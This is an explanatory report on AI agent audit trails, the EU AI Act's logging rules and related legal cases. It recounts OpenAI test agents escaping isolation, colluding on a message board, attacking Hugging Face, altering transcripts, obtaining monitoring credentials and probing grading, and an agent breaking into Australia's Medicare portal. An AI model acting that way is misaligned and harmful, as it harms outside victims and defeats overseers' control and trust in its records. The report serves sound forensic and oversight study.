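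Evidence about disposition comes from patterns across many varied cases. If the agent overpays mainly when an order number resembles a price, it is probably confusing the two. If it overpays one group of customers whatever their order numbers, the shop should look for another explanation. Neither pattern shows where the tendency came from. To attribute it to training, someone has to compare versions of the model that differ in the suspected training step.

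Young describes how Chen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for its results. The models then exploited hints more often, but mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Training can therefore create a tendency that hardly ever shows in the written reasoning.

Comparisons between finished models from different companies are weaker evidence. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes a tendency to depart from the assigned task to alignment training, which is meant to make models behave acceptably. In its test with source texts, Claude Sonnet justified overriding the task in 65.1% of its reasoning traces, for example by arguing that a source was misinformation. DeepSeek-V3 remained faithful in 81.3% of cases. The two models also differ in data, design and size, so this comparison alone can't show that alignment training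 caused the difference in behavior.

The shop can't normally compare training versions itself, because the provider holds them. But it can give the provider the exact model version, the full input and a set of similar failures from its audit trail. The provider can then test whether an earlier version makes the same mistake on the same orders.

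## Reconstructing the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident was much harder to reconstruct than the refund run, which involves one agent and eight records. An investigator with doubts about the refund run can also ask Okafor. In the July incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each investigated, and both published their reports on August 26.

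### From the first alert to the link with Hugging Face

These dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Heavy agent activity brings down an internal server. Responders find that agents had taken control of it, replace it, and let the tests resume |
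| July 8 | Agents start a new message board on the replacement server |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI's responders to start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its own agents to the intrusion |

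On June 27, the responders already knew which test was behind the alert and that its agents were using an internal server as a message board. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue. It says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response still hadn't recognised that the board existed or that its messages were significant. An investigator couldn't learn why from any agent transcript and would need a record of the responders' own decision, including what they saw and who decided, just as the refund trail needs an entry for Okafor's review.

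The link on July 20 came from comparing the two companies' records. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim three days earlier. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

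OpenAI later applied newer checks to the stored runs and found that an automatic reviewer from its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. It also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. These are policy re-evaluations, so they show that an alert would have gone out, but not that anyone would have acted on it. For example, the run continued after an actual alert on June 27.

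### The evidence given to the outside researchers

The outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August.

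OpenAI gave the investigators two main sources: a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 of free API credits, mostly to have AI models read the material. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so they couldn't run it, and their conclusions about causes rest on reading the records.

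The first set of transcripts was incomplete. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of intrusion. To test how much these covered, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched again and found the writers of six of the fifteen. A larger sample suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

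OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for runs that had used the board. Some were already in the first set. When the researchers repeated the test with 100 new messages, they traced 93 to the exact action and six more to an agent. They conclude that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone is slightly less conclusive, since tracing 99 of 100 messages gives a 95% confidence interval from about 94.5% to nearly 100%.

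The transcripts have gaps, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that they contain a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Some end early. In others, the agent's working environment reset to an earlier state, which erased the recent part of the transcript. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent that had been reset in this way, and its later reasoning mentions messages that were still on the board but that it had no memory of sending.

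The test also can't reveal messages sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the internal server. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services. The researchers think these exchanges accounted for a small share of the communication.

### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover these with the time and computing power available. The researchers therefore looked for places where a tool result had shown an agent the current time, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw the time at t₁ and again at t₂, with n transcript messages between them, the estimate for message k is:

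t = t₁ + (k / n)(t₂ − t₁)

Suppose the clock showed 12:00 and then 12:10, with 20 messages in between. The formula gives every message the same duration, so it puts the fifth message at 12:02:30. But if the fourth was a download that took nine minutes, the fifth came after 12:09.

To test the method, the researchers hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test gives little evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without any. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

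That level of accuracy is enough to show that the attack came after the search for credentials, but it is less useful for showing which agent copied another. The board received 1,188 messages in its first three hours, or between six and seven a minute, so an error of one minute can place an answer before its question. In one case, an agent appeared to have altered its transcript before the board existed. The researchers now think the time, the order or the classification was wrong.

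Even the board's starting time depends on what counts as a message. OpenAI puts the first write to the board at 16:01 UTC on July 8, while Wijk and colleagues put its founding at about 23:00. They also say the founding agent made test entries for about seven hours before it posted a request for help, so OpenAI may have counted the first test entry as the first message.

### Sorting the messages

The board's 1.2 million entries included many fragments of files that agents had split to fit the length limit. With AI help, the researchers wrote text patterns that sorted entries by structure and by opening words, such as "ASK" or "RESULT". These patterns classified about 93% of the entries, including 37,597 as information or ideas and 19,327 as questions or requests. The method is easy to repeat but can misclassify entries, and the researchers expect most of the 351 entries in one category to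 be false matches.

A message's opening words don't show what it was about, and many messages made no sense on their own, so GPT-5.6 Sol went through the transcripts in sections and picked out the most important messages each agent had written or read. It summarised each one using the surrounding text and matched writers with readers. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work. The researchers didn't have time to check exactly what context Terra had received.

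The resulting collection had about 110,000 messages, far more than the board held. It included duplicates and a probably larger number of messages that agents had tried and failed to post. Terra couldn't reliably distinguish attempts to influence the grading from attempts to tamper with records, so the researchers merged the two categories.

They also had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour. One search gave an estimate of about 700 agents joining the attack. A search for agents that had considered warning a person returned ten cases. Only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents went on to warn anyone.

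### The AI readers' mistakes

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the analysis and checked selected passages themselves, because there was too much text for them to read it all. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about thirty years to read full-time.

They report that one AI reader missed a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and that nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings.

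The AI readers also tended to accept the attacking agents' point of view. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful change to a private Hugging Face code repository with an innocent description, and the reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change. In The Indian Express, Wijk calls the readers "very credulous" and says the agents' private vocabulary often confused the readers.

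GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident and had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was out of bounds. The researchers didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. A second reading by a model from another company would have reduced this risk, though both models could still have made the same mistake.

The human researchers misread things too. They first mistook part of one agent's name for a stage of a project and didn't correct this until their third visit. Their notes also had gaps. They lost track of which agent had written one quoted passage and no longer remember some of the searches from their first visit. They could read the transcripts only at OpenAI's offices, so they couldn't check some anecdotes while writing the report elsewhere. An investigation like this needs its own audit trail that links each claim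 to a specific position in a transcript.

### Records within the agents' reach

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. All the alterations they found were small tests. An early search for deception missed them, and the researchers learned of them only on their third visit. The later search also missed some known cases, so the true share is probably higher.

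OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. Both statements could be true if those systems use a different log from the transcripts that the researchers received, but neither report establishes whether they do. The researchers hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their assignment.

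The message board had a similar weakness. Agents gained administrator control of its server on July 13 and again on July 19, before OpenAI made the copy on July 20. The researchers saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no case where they succeeded. They think significant changes are unlikely, but they had no transcripts from July 19 that could rule them out.

At least one record of each action should therefore come from a source the agent can't write to. Keeping the log on a separate system isn't enough if the agents can get into it too, and on July 19 they also obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

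Responders can also remove evidence while fixing a problem. When OpenAI replaced the internal server on July 6, the new one started without the old board's messages. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, but the outside researchers saw only one transcript from before the change.

### Which agent did what

OpenAI had given many of its research runs the same credential for the internal server. Neither report discusses how this affected attribution, but if 1,200 agents use one account, an access log that records only the account can't show which of them acted. The shop would have the same problem if all its agents made refunds through one login. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs in early July, after the outage.

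The agents used exposed credentials of Hugging Face users, so a Hugging Face log that identified actors only by account would point to users who had nothing to do with the attack.

The names on the board were weak evidence too, because any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one agent posted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages, a tiny share of the total. But nothing independent tied a key to a particular agent, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

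Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. With the fuller set of transcripts, they could match nearly any message to the action that posted it, and they concluded that the names were usually reliable. This matching requires the transcript of almost every agent that used the board, but it doesn't depend on names or accounts.

### Access, scope and redactions

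OpenAI set the period for the outside investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the researchers on seven questions. Nearly all the transcripts the researchers read dated from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, how well the company's safeguards worked, or its response and planned remedies.

OpenAI could also redact any information that wasn't public. It limited the published report to thirty verbatim passages of reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. A paraphrase of terse, ambiguous text already contains an interpretation, which matters for questions such as whether an agent knew it was breaking the rules. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the main model and how often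 the resets occurred. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out.

Some critics thought these terms were too narrow. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of the events, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure is probably better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the causes. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, pointed out that outsiders already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have trade secrets.

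Wijk and colleagues are more favourable, describing OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and the exercise as "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. They took no payment apart from the API credits. They acknowledge that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would use the experience to improve its support for future investigations.

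The history of the investigation gives the critics a strong argument. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. If the work had ended there, the researchers would have had transcripts covering perhaps 30% of the relevant activity and wouldn't have known about the altered ones. OpenAI extended their access when the tracing test exposed the gap, which supports their praise, but it had no obligation to them to do so. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, says that even reporting such incidents is still voluntary.

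### What the records support

| Status | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Agents that should have been isolated exchanged tens of thousands of messages | The board's contents, matched with transcripts |
| Established | OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face intrusion | Matching evidence from both companies |
| Established | Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task | Raw reasoning text |
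| Probable | About 700 agents took part | A model's classification of the transcripts |
| Probable | No agent warned a person | A model's search of the transcripts |
| Probable | Tasks that agents couldn't solve led many of them to the board | OpenAI's comparison of test results with messages |
| Probable | Most agents joined mainly to learn how the test was graded | A model's reading of 100 transcripts |
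| Outside the records | Why many agents stopped at the same moment on July 12 | The researchers suspect an outside process but found no record of one |
| Outside the researchers' scope | How training produced the behaviour, and how far agents got into OpenAI's systems after July 13 | OpenAI's account alone |

Both reports describe an agent finding working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 UTC on July 10, but the number remains uncertain. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues count two. The reasoning text shows what an agent wrote about the limits of its task, but not why it acted.

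The finding about unsolvable tasks has fairly good support. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents also wrote in their reasoning that their tasks were impossible. A rerun with only solvable tasks would test this finding better.

The two reports differ most on motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, whereas the outside researchers think they were mainly seeking information about the grading. An AI reader examined 100 agents that had joined in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the grading system and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the grading system for about 60% and solutions or runs for about 30%. The researchers say that the two motives were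 often hard to separate and that they didn't have time to check the labels.

OpenAI reports that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model. OpenAI also created a test that measures how often models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary results, the rate of these attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and harness used in OpenAI's products. These results don't show whether those instructions would have stopped the agents in July.

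## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires some logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the Act doesn't specify most of what the logs must contain.

### When an agent is part of a high-risk system

The Act regulates "AI systems", defined as machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. An agent fits this definition. The *provider* of a system is the party that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer* is the party that uses it. Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its *intended purpose*, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

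An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are certain regulated products, or safety components of them, if the product needs an outside assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The shop's refund agent fits neither category, so the Act's high-risk logging rules don't apply to it.

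The Act's logging requirements apply to an agent that screens consumer loans. Suppose a bank uses an agent built by a software company, and Ms. Novak, who earns €2,400 a month, applies for a loan that would cost her €300 a month. The agent finds €700 of existing monthly payments and calculates that her debts would take up 1,000 / 2,400, or 41.7%, of her income. The bank's limit is 40%, so the agent recommends rejection and a loan officer agrees. But €120 of the €700 was for a car loan she had already repaid, so the correct figure is 880 / 2,400, or 36.7%.

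Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, except those used to detect financial fraud. An agent that assessed only companies would fall outside this entry. Article 6(3) also exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, perhaps including one that only checks whether a payslip is attached. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and assessing Ms. Novak's finances is profiling. If the bank itself set a general-purpose agent to screen loans, Article 25 would make the bank the provider, so it would also have to build the logging.

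Being an agent doesn't make a system high-risk under the Act. The 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies used to define which systems an outside assessor is qualified to examine.

### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act and postponed the main high-risk duties, including logging and human oversight. These duties apply from December 2, 2027 to Annex III systems, such as the loan agent, and from August 2, 2028 to systems covered by the product rules. The Omnibus cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

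In the current Agent Audit Trail draft, published more than three weeks later, Sharif still writes that the Act "enters full application on 2 August 2026". Many provisions did begin to apply on that date, which was the general starting date, but even before the Omnibus the last rules weren't due to apply until August 2027.

If the bank starts using the loan agent before the high-risk duties apply, the Act will cover it only after a significant change to its design. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant change. A bank that relies on this exemption therefore needs a record of every version of the model, prompt and tools, even though the logging duty doesn't yet apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

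The Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, but not the separate chapter that contains the articles on serious incidents and explanations. Those articles depend on the classification, so the more natural reading is that they have little practical effect on the loan agent before December 2027.

### What Article 12 says

Article 12(1) requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Under Article 12(2), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

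- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

Sharif wrongly paraphrases Article 12(2) as requiring logging to "conform to recognized standards or common specifications". Article 12(2) mentions neither. The Commission's 2021 proposal had a similar sentence that isn't in the final law. A bank can therefore comply without adopting the Agent Audit Trail format or any other standard.

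Article 12(3) is the only part that lists minimum log contents, and it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Sharif's compliance checklist presents this list as a general requirement and attributes it to Article 12(1). It also proposes logging a hash in place of the input data, although the law requires the data itself.

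The Act requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the loan agent but doesn't define "event". The provider has to decide which events to log and may have to defend that choice to an authority.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 16(e), quoted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, on the terms set out in Article 19. Article 26(6), quoted in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Sharif wrongly attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12(1), and recommends 12 months for high-risk systems.

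Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of their financial services documentation, so the retention period for that documentation presumably applies to the logs. They can also meet the Act's basic monitoring duty by following those governance rules.

The phrase "under their control" limits the bank's duty to logs it controls, which may leave out some it needs. If the software company hosts the agent, it holds most of the logs. If a third company runs the language model, only that company may have the exact text the model received. The bank should therefore secure access to both companies' records by contract.

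### Oversight, incidents and explanations

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, including by overriding their outputs. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither provision expressly requires a log entry for each review. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organisational chart isn't enough evidence of oversight. It recommends documenting the named reviewer, their authority, what triggers an intervention, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. In Ms. Novak's case, a record of what the loan officer saw would show whether the repaid car loan was on screen.

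Serious incidents create a stronger practical need for records. These incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a pattern of discriminatory rejections could qualify. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The bank, as deployer, must tell the provider immediately, then the authorities.

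The relevant records are those that show when staff became aware of the problem, which an agent's transcript can't establish, and those that help the provider assess the causal link. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, draft Commission guidance treats an indirect link as enough, so the bank can't avoid the duty just because a loan officer made the final decision.

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A developer who wants to test a new prompt should therefore work on a copy and preserve the original model version, settings and code.

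Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on an Annex III system has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Ms. Novak could learn that the agent recommended rejection because her debt ratio was 41.7%, but the article doesn't entitle her to the full log. The bank needs the figures behind the ratio to answer her properly. It can't safely rely on the agent's written reasoning instead, because that can omit factors that influenced the result.

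Article 86 sets no deadline for her request. If she asks after the logs have gone, the bank may still have the rejection letter but be unable to explain the €700.

### Which records the loan agent needs

Applied to the loan agent after December 2, 2027, the articles lead to these results:

| Record or capability | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recording of events relevant to risk, substantial modification and monitoring | Clearly required | Article 12(1) and (2) |
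| Keeping the logs under the bank's control | Clearly required | Article 26(6) |
| Recommendation, main figures and model version for each application | Reasonable reading | Monitoring would be difficult without them |
| Verdict of each policy check | Reasonable reading, if the check is part of the AI system | A denial or escalation can indicate a risk |
| Loan officer's identity and changes | Reasonable reading | They are evidence of oversight, but Article 12 names reviewers only for biometric systems |
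| Full text of every draft | Not required | The Act doesn't mention drafts |
| Hash chain, signatures and pre-execution records | Not required | The Act doesn't prescribe these methods |
| Ability to replay a run | Not required | The Act requires traceability, which a readable log can provide |

If the loan officer decides by reading the agent's draft assessment, that draft is the system's output, and the bank would struggle to monitor the agent without some record of it. A structured record of the recommendation and figures could be enough, though the bank may sometimes need to keep the full draft. There is less basis in the Act for keeping an unsent rejection letter that repeats the same information.

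Whether a policy verdict belongs in an Article 12 log depends largely on where the check runs. If the 40% limit is part of the software company's agent, its result probably belongs in the log. If the limit runs in the bank's separate lending system, the agent may never record the result, and the bank would have to keep the verdict for its own reasons and link it to the agent's log. A routine "allow" is also less obviously relevant to risk than a denial, but without any "allow" verdicts, no one could calculate how often the limit blocks applicants.

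Anyone with the list of payments can find the mistake in Ms. Novak's case without replay, by redoing the division and comparing the €120 with the lender's record. Replay would help test why the agent included that payment, so it could support the investigation that the Act requires after a serious incident. The Act lets the provider choose how to investigate.

### The standards still in preparation

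The two draft standards that Sharif misidentifies may eventually give providers more detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI system logging, and the European prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

The two drafts would have different legal effects. Under the Act, a provider that follows a *harmonised standard* is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. prEN 18229-1 can't yet provide that presumption because it is still a draft European standard, as "prEN" indicates. An international standard doesn't provide it automatically either. A provider may still use both drafts as guides, but following them doesn't establish that the loan agent's logs are sufficient.

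### Erasure against evidence

Keeping everything would help a bank answer later questions, but the bank would then hold payslips, account details and perhaps information about an applicant's family. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Its Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances.

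The bank can refuse to erase data that it must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. If Ms. Novak asked for erasure while financial services law still required the bank to keep parts of the log, the bank could keep those parts, but that requirement wouldn't justify keeping every document the agent had opened. The AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't override data protection law either, because Article 26(6) makes an express exception for it.

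The conflict is harder to resolve for data whose value becomes clear only later. Testing whether the agent rejects one ethnic group more often requires knowing applicants' ethnicity, but the bank would normally have good reason to keep that out of the agent's log. The Omnibus allows deployers as well as providers to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias. It allows this only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and under safeguards, so it doesn't justify adding ethnicity to every record in case someone asks for it.

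As a workable compromise, the bank could keep the recommendation, the figures behind the ratio, the versions and the loan officer's decision for as long as the law requires, and delete the full documents earlier unless a complaint or investigation is open. If a complaint arrived after the documents were deleted, investigators could recheck the calculation but could not tell whether the agent had misread a payslip.

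### What keeping only a hash achieves

Many designs try to avoid this conflict by deleting the content and keeping its hash. Suppose the bank deletes its copy of the rejection letter but Ms. Novak still has hers. If she supplies an exact copy of the file, the bank can use the hash to confirm that it matches the deleted one, but it can't do this with a scan of a printed copy.

If nobody has the original, the bank can't use the hash to explain the decision to Ms. Novak. The hash would also be a poor answer to a request from an equality body. Under the Omnibus, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can go through the market surveillance authority to obtain documentation kept under the Act, in accessible language and a machine-readable format.

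A hash can also be personal data. If the record links the hash to Ms. Novak's application number, and the bank can link that number to her, the hash is still information about her. Deleting the application number may not help if the hashed content is as easy to guess as the refund amounts were.

Sharif's advice on erasure is inconsistent. Sharif says that a tombstone replacing a deleted record should keep the hash of the full original content, if the record had one, and claims that this approach removes all personal data. But Sharif also tells organisations to look for personal data "even in hashed form" and to respond to erasure requests within 30 days. An organisation that did so might have to remove the hash that the tombstone is supposed to keep.

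Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing makes guessing the text impractical. When the bank erases the record, it can also destroy that value to remove the link to Ms. Novak, but it can then no longer confirm a copy she produces.

### Models that never reach the market

The Act has separate duties for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it describes as posing *systemic risk*. Article 55 requires these providers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay and to protect the model and its infrastructure. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains why these duties may not have covered the July incident. They begin when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI says the main model behind the intrusion was an internal research model it never released.

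The Act defines "placing on the market" as first making an AI system or model available on the EU market. Another term, "putting into service", covers a company's own use, but only of AI systems, not of models by themselves. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before release. An internal test can therefore harm outsiders without triggering Article 55. The high-risk logging rules don't apply either, because a cybersecurity test isn't an Annex III use.

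Two arguments support a wider reading. The first relies on a recital, which helps to interpret the Act but doesn't create duties of its own. It excludes purely internal uses of a model when they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The July agents used other people's credentials, so OpenAI's use might not qualify for the exclusion, but that alone wouldn't place the model on the market. The second argument is that if GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, was already on the EU market and met the systemic-risk test, its part in the intrusion could have been reportable even if the internal model's part was not.

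Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish agent traces showing what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. According to The Next Web, 15 US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena. Such orders can protect existing records but can't recover the parts of transcripts that disappeared when an agent's environment reset.

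## Responsibility in the Air Canada and Medicare portal cases

Establishing what an AI system did is a separate task from deciding who is responsible for it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay for a mistake by its chatbot, although the tribunal knew almost nothing about how the chatbot worked. In 2026 OpenAI could describe in detail how one of its agents had broken into the Australian government's Medicare portal, but nobody had paid a penalty for it by the end of November.

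*Authority* is about whether anyone permitted the action, *fault* is about whether someone failed to take proper care, and *liability* is about who must pay or accept a penalty under the law. Each can involve a different party. If Okafor had approved the $1,875 refund, she would have authorised it, the developer might have been at fault for an agent that confuses order numbers with amounts, and the shop would have borne the loss.

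### A screenshot and a refund claim

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the reply, customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied six days after buying the first ticket, but didn't get the refund.

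British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ruled on the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing and on very little evidence: a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, part of the linked page, and emails between the two sides. In one email, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

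Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers described this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but the airline's argument was broader because it would also have covered human employees. Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

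He treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

| What Moffatt had to prove | Why Rivers accepted it |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It was selling a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The chatbot's reply contradicted the linked page |
| Air Canada was negligent | It hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and couldn't say why customers should check one part of its site against another |
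| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer had no reason to know which part of the site was right |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

Air Canada also lost on two points because it produced no documents. It relied on its contract terms without supplying them, so that defence failed. It offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers inferred that the evidence wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way. A company with a detailed audit trail could be in the same position if it refused to show it to a tribunal.

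The award was 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. Rivers listed his inputs, so anyone can redo the calculation and find its two errors. The fares of $794.98 and $845.38 add up to $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 stated in the decision. The reduced outbound fare should be $464.23, but the decision gives $474.23. With both corrected, the damages would be $670.88.

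### When a dispute would need the trace

Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers couldn't know whether it used a language model or a fixed script. He also had no system log or software version. He didn't need this information to decide the case, because the airline had conceded that the words were misleading and the rule he applied didn't depend on how the chatbot had produced them.

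The tribunal would have needed the stored conversation if Air Canada had called the screenshot a forgery, or claimed that Moffatt had steered the chatbot into a false answer earlier in the conversation. To prove it had taken reasonable care, an airline would need its test results, the chatbot's version history and any earlier complaints. If Air Canada had tried to recover the money from a software supplier, a court would have had to establish whether the error began in the airline's policy text or in the supplier's product, which is hard to do without a trace.

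The reasoning on damages also limits what the case implies for the refund email, because damages put claimants where they would have been without the false statement. If the shop had promised Dana $1,875 and paid her $42, she probably could not claim the difference on this ground unless she had spent money because of the promise. Whether the email was a binding contract is a separate question.

The decision carries little weight as precedent. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal academics, Hedley (2024) calls it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, although he expected many similar cases to follow. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The chatbot also only gave information.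 If it had changed a booking or issued a refund, the parties might have argued over whether the airline had authorized it to do so, an issue that didn't arise in this case.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case did involve an agent's actions. In June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal agent without its public models' usual safeguards. Its task was to research public spending on skin disease medicines in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures from the national health insurance scheme.

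OpenAI later emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, to explain the break-in. The agent had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back.

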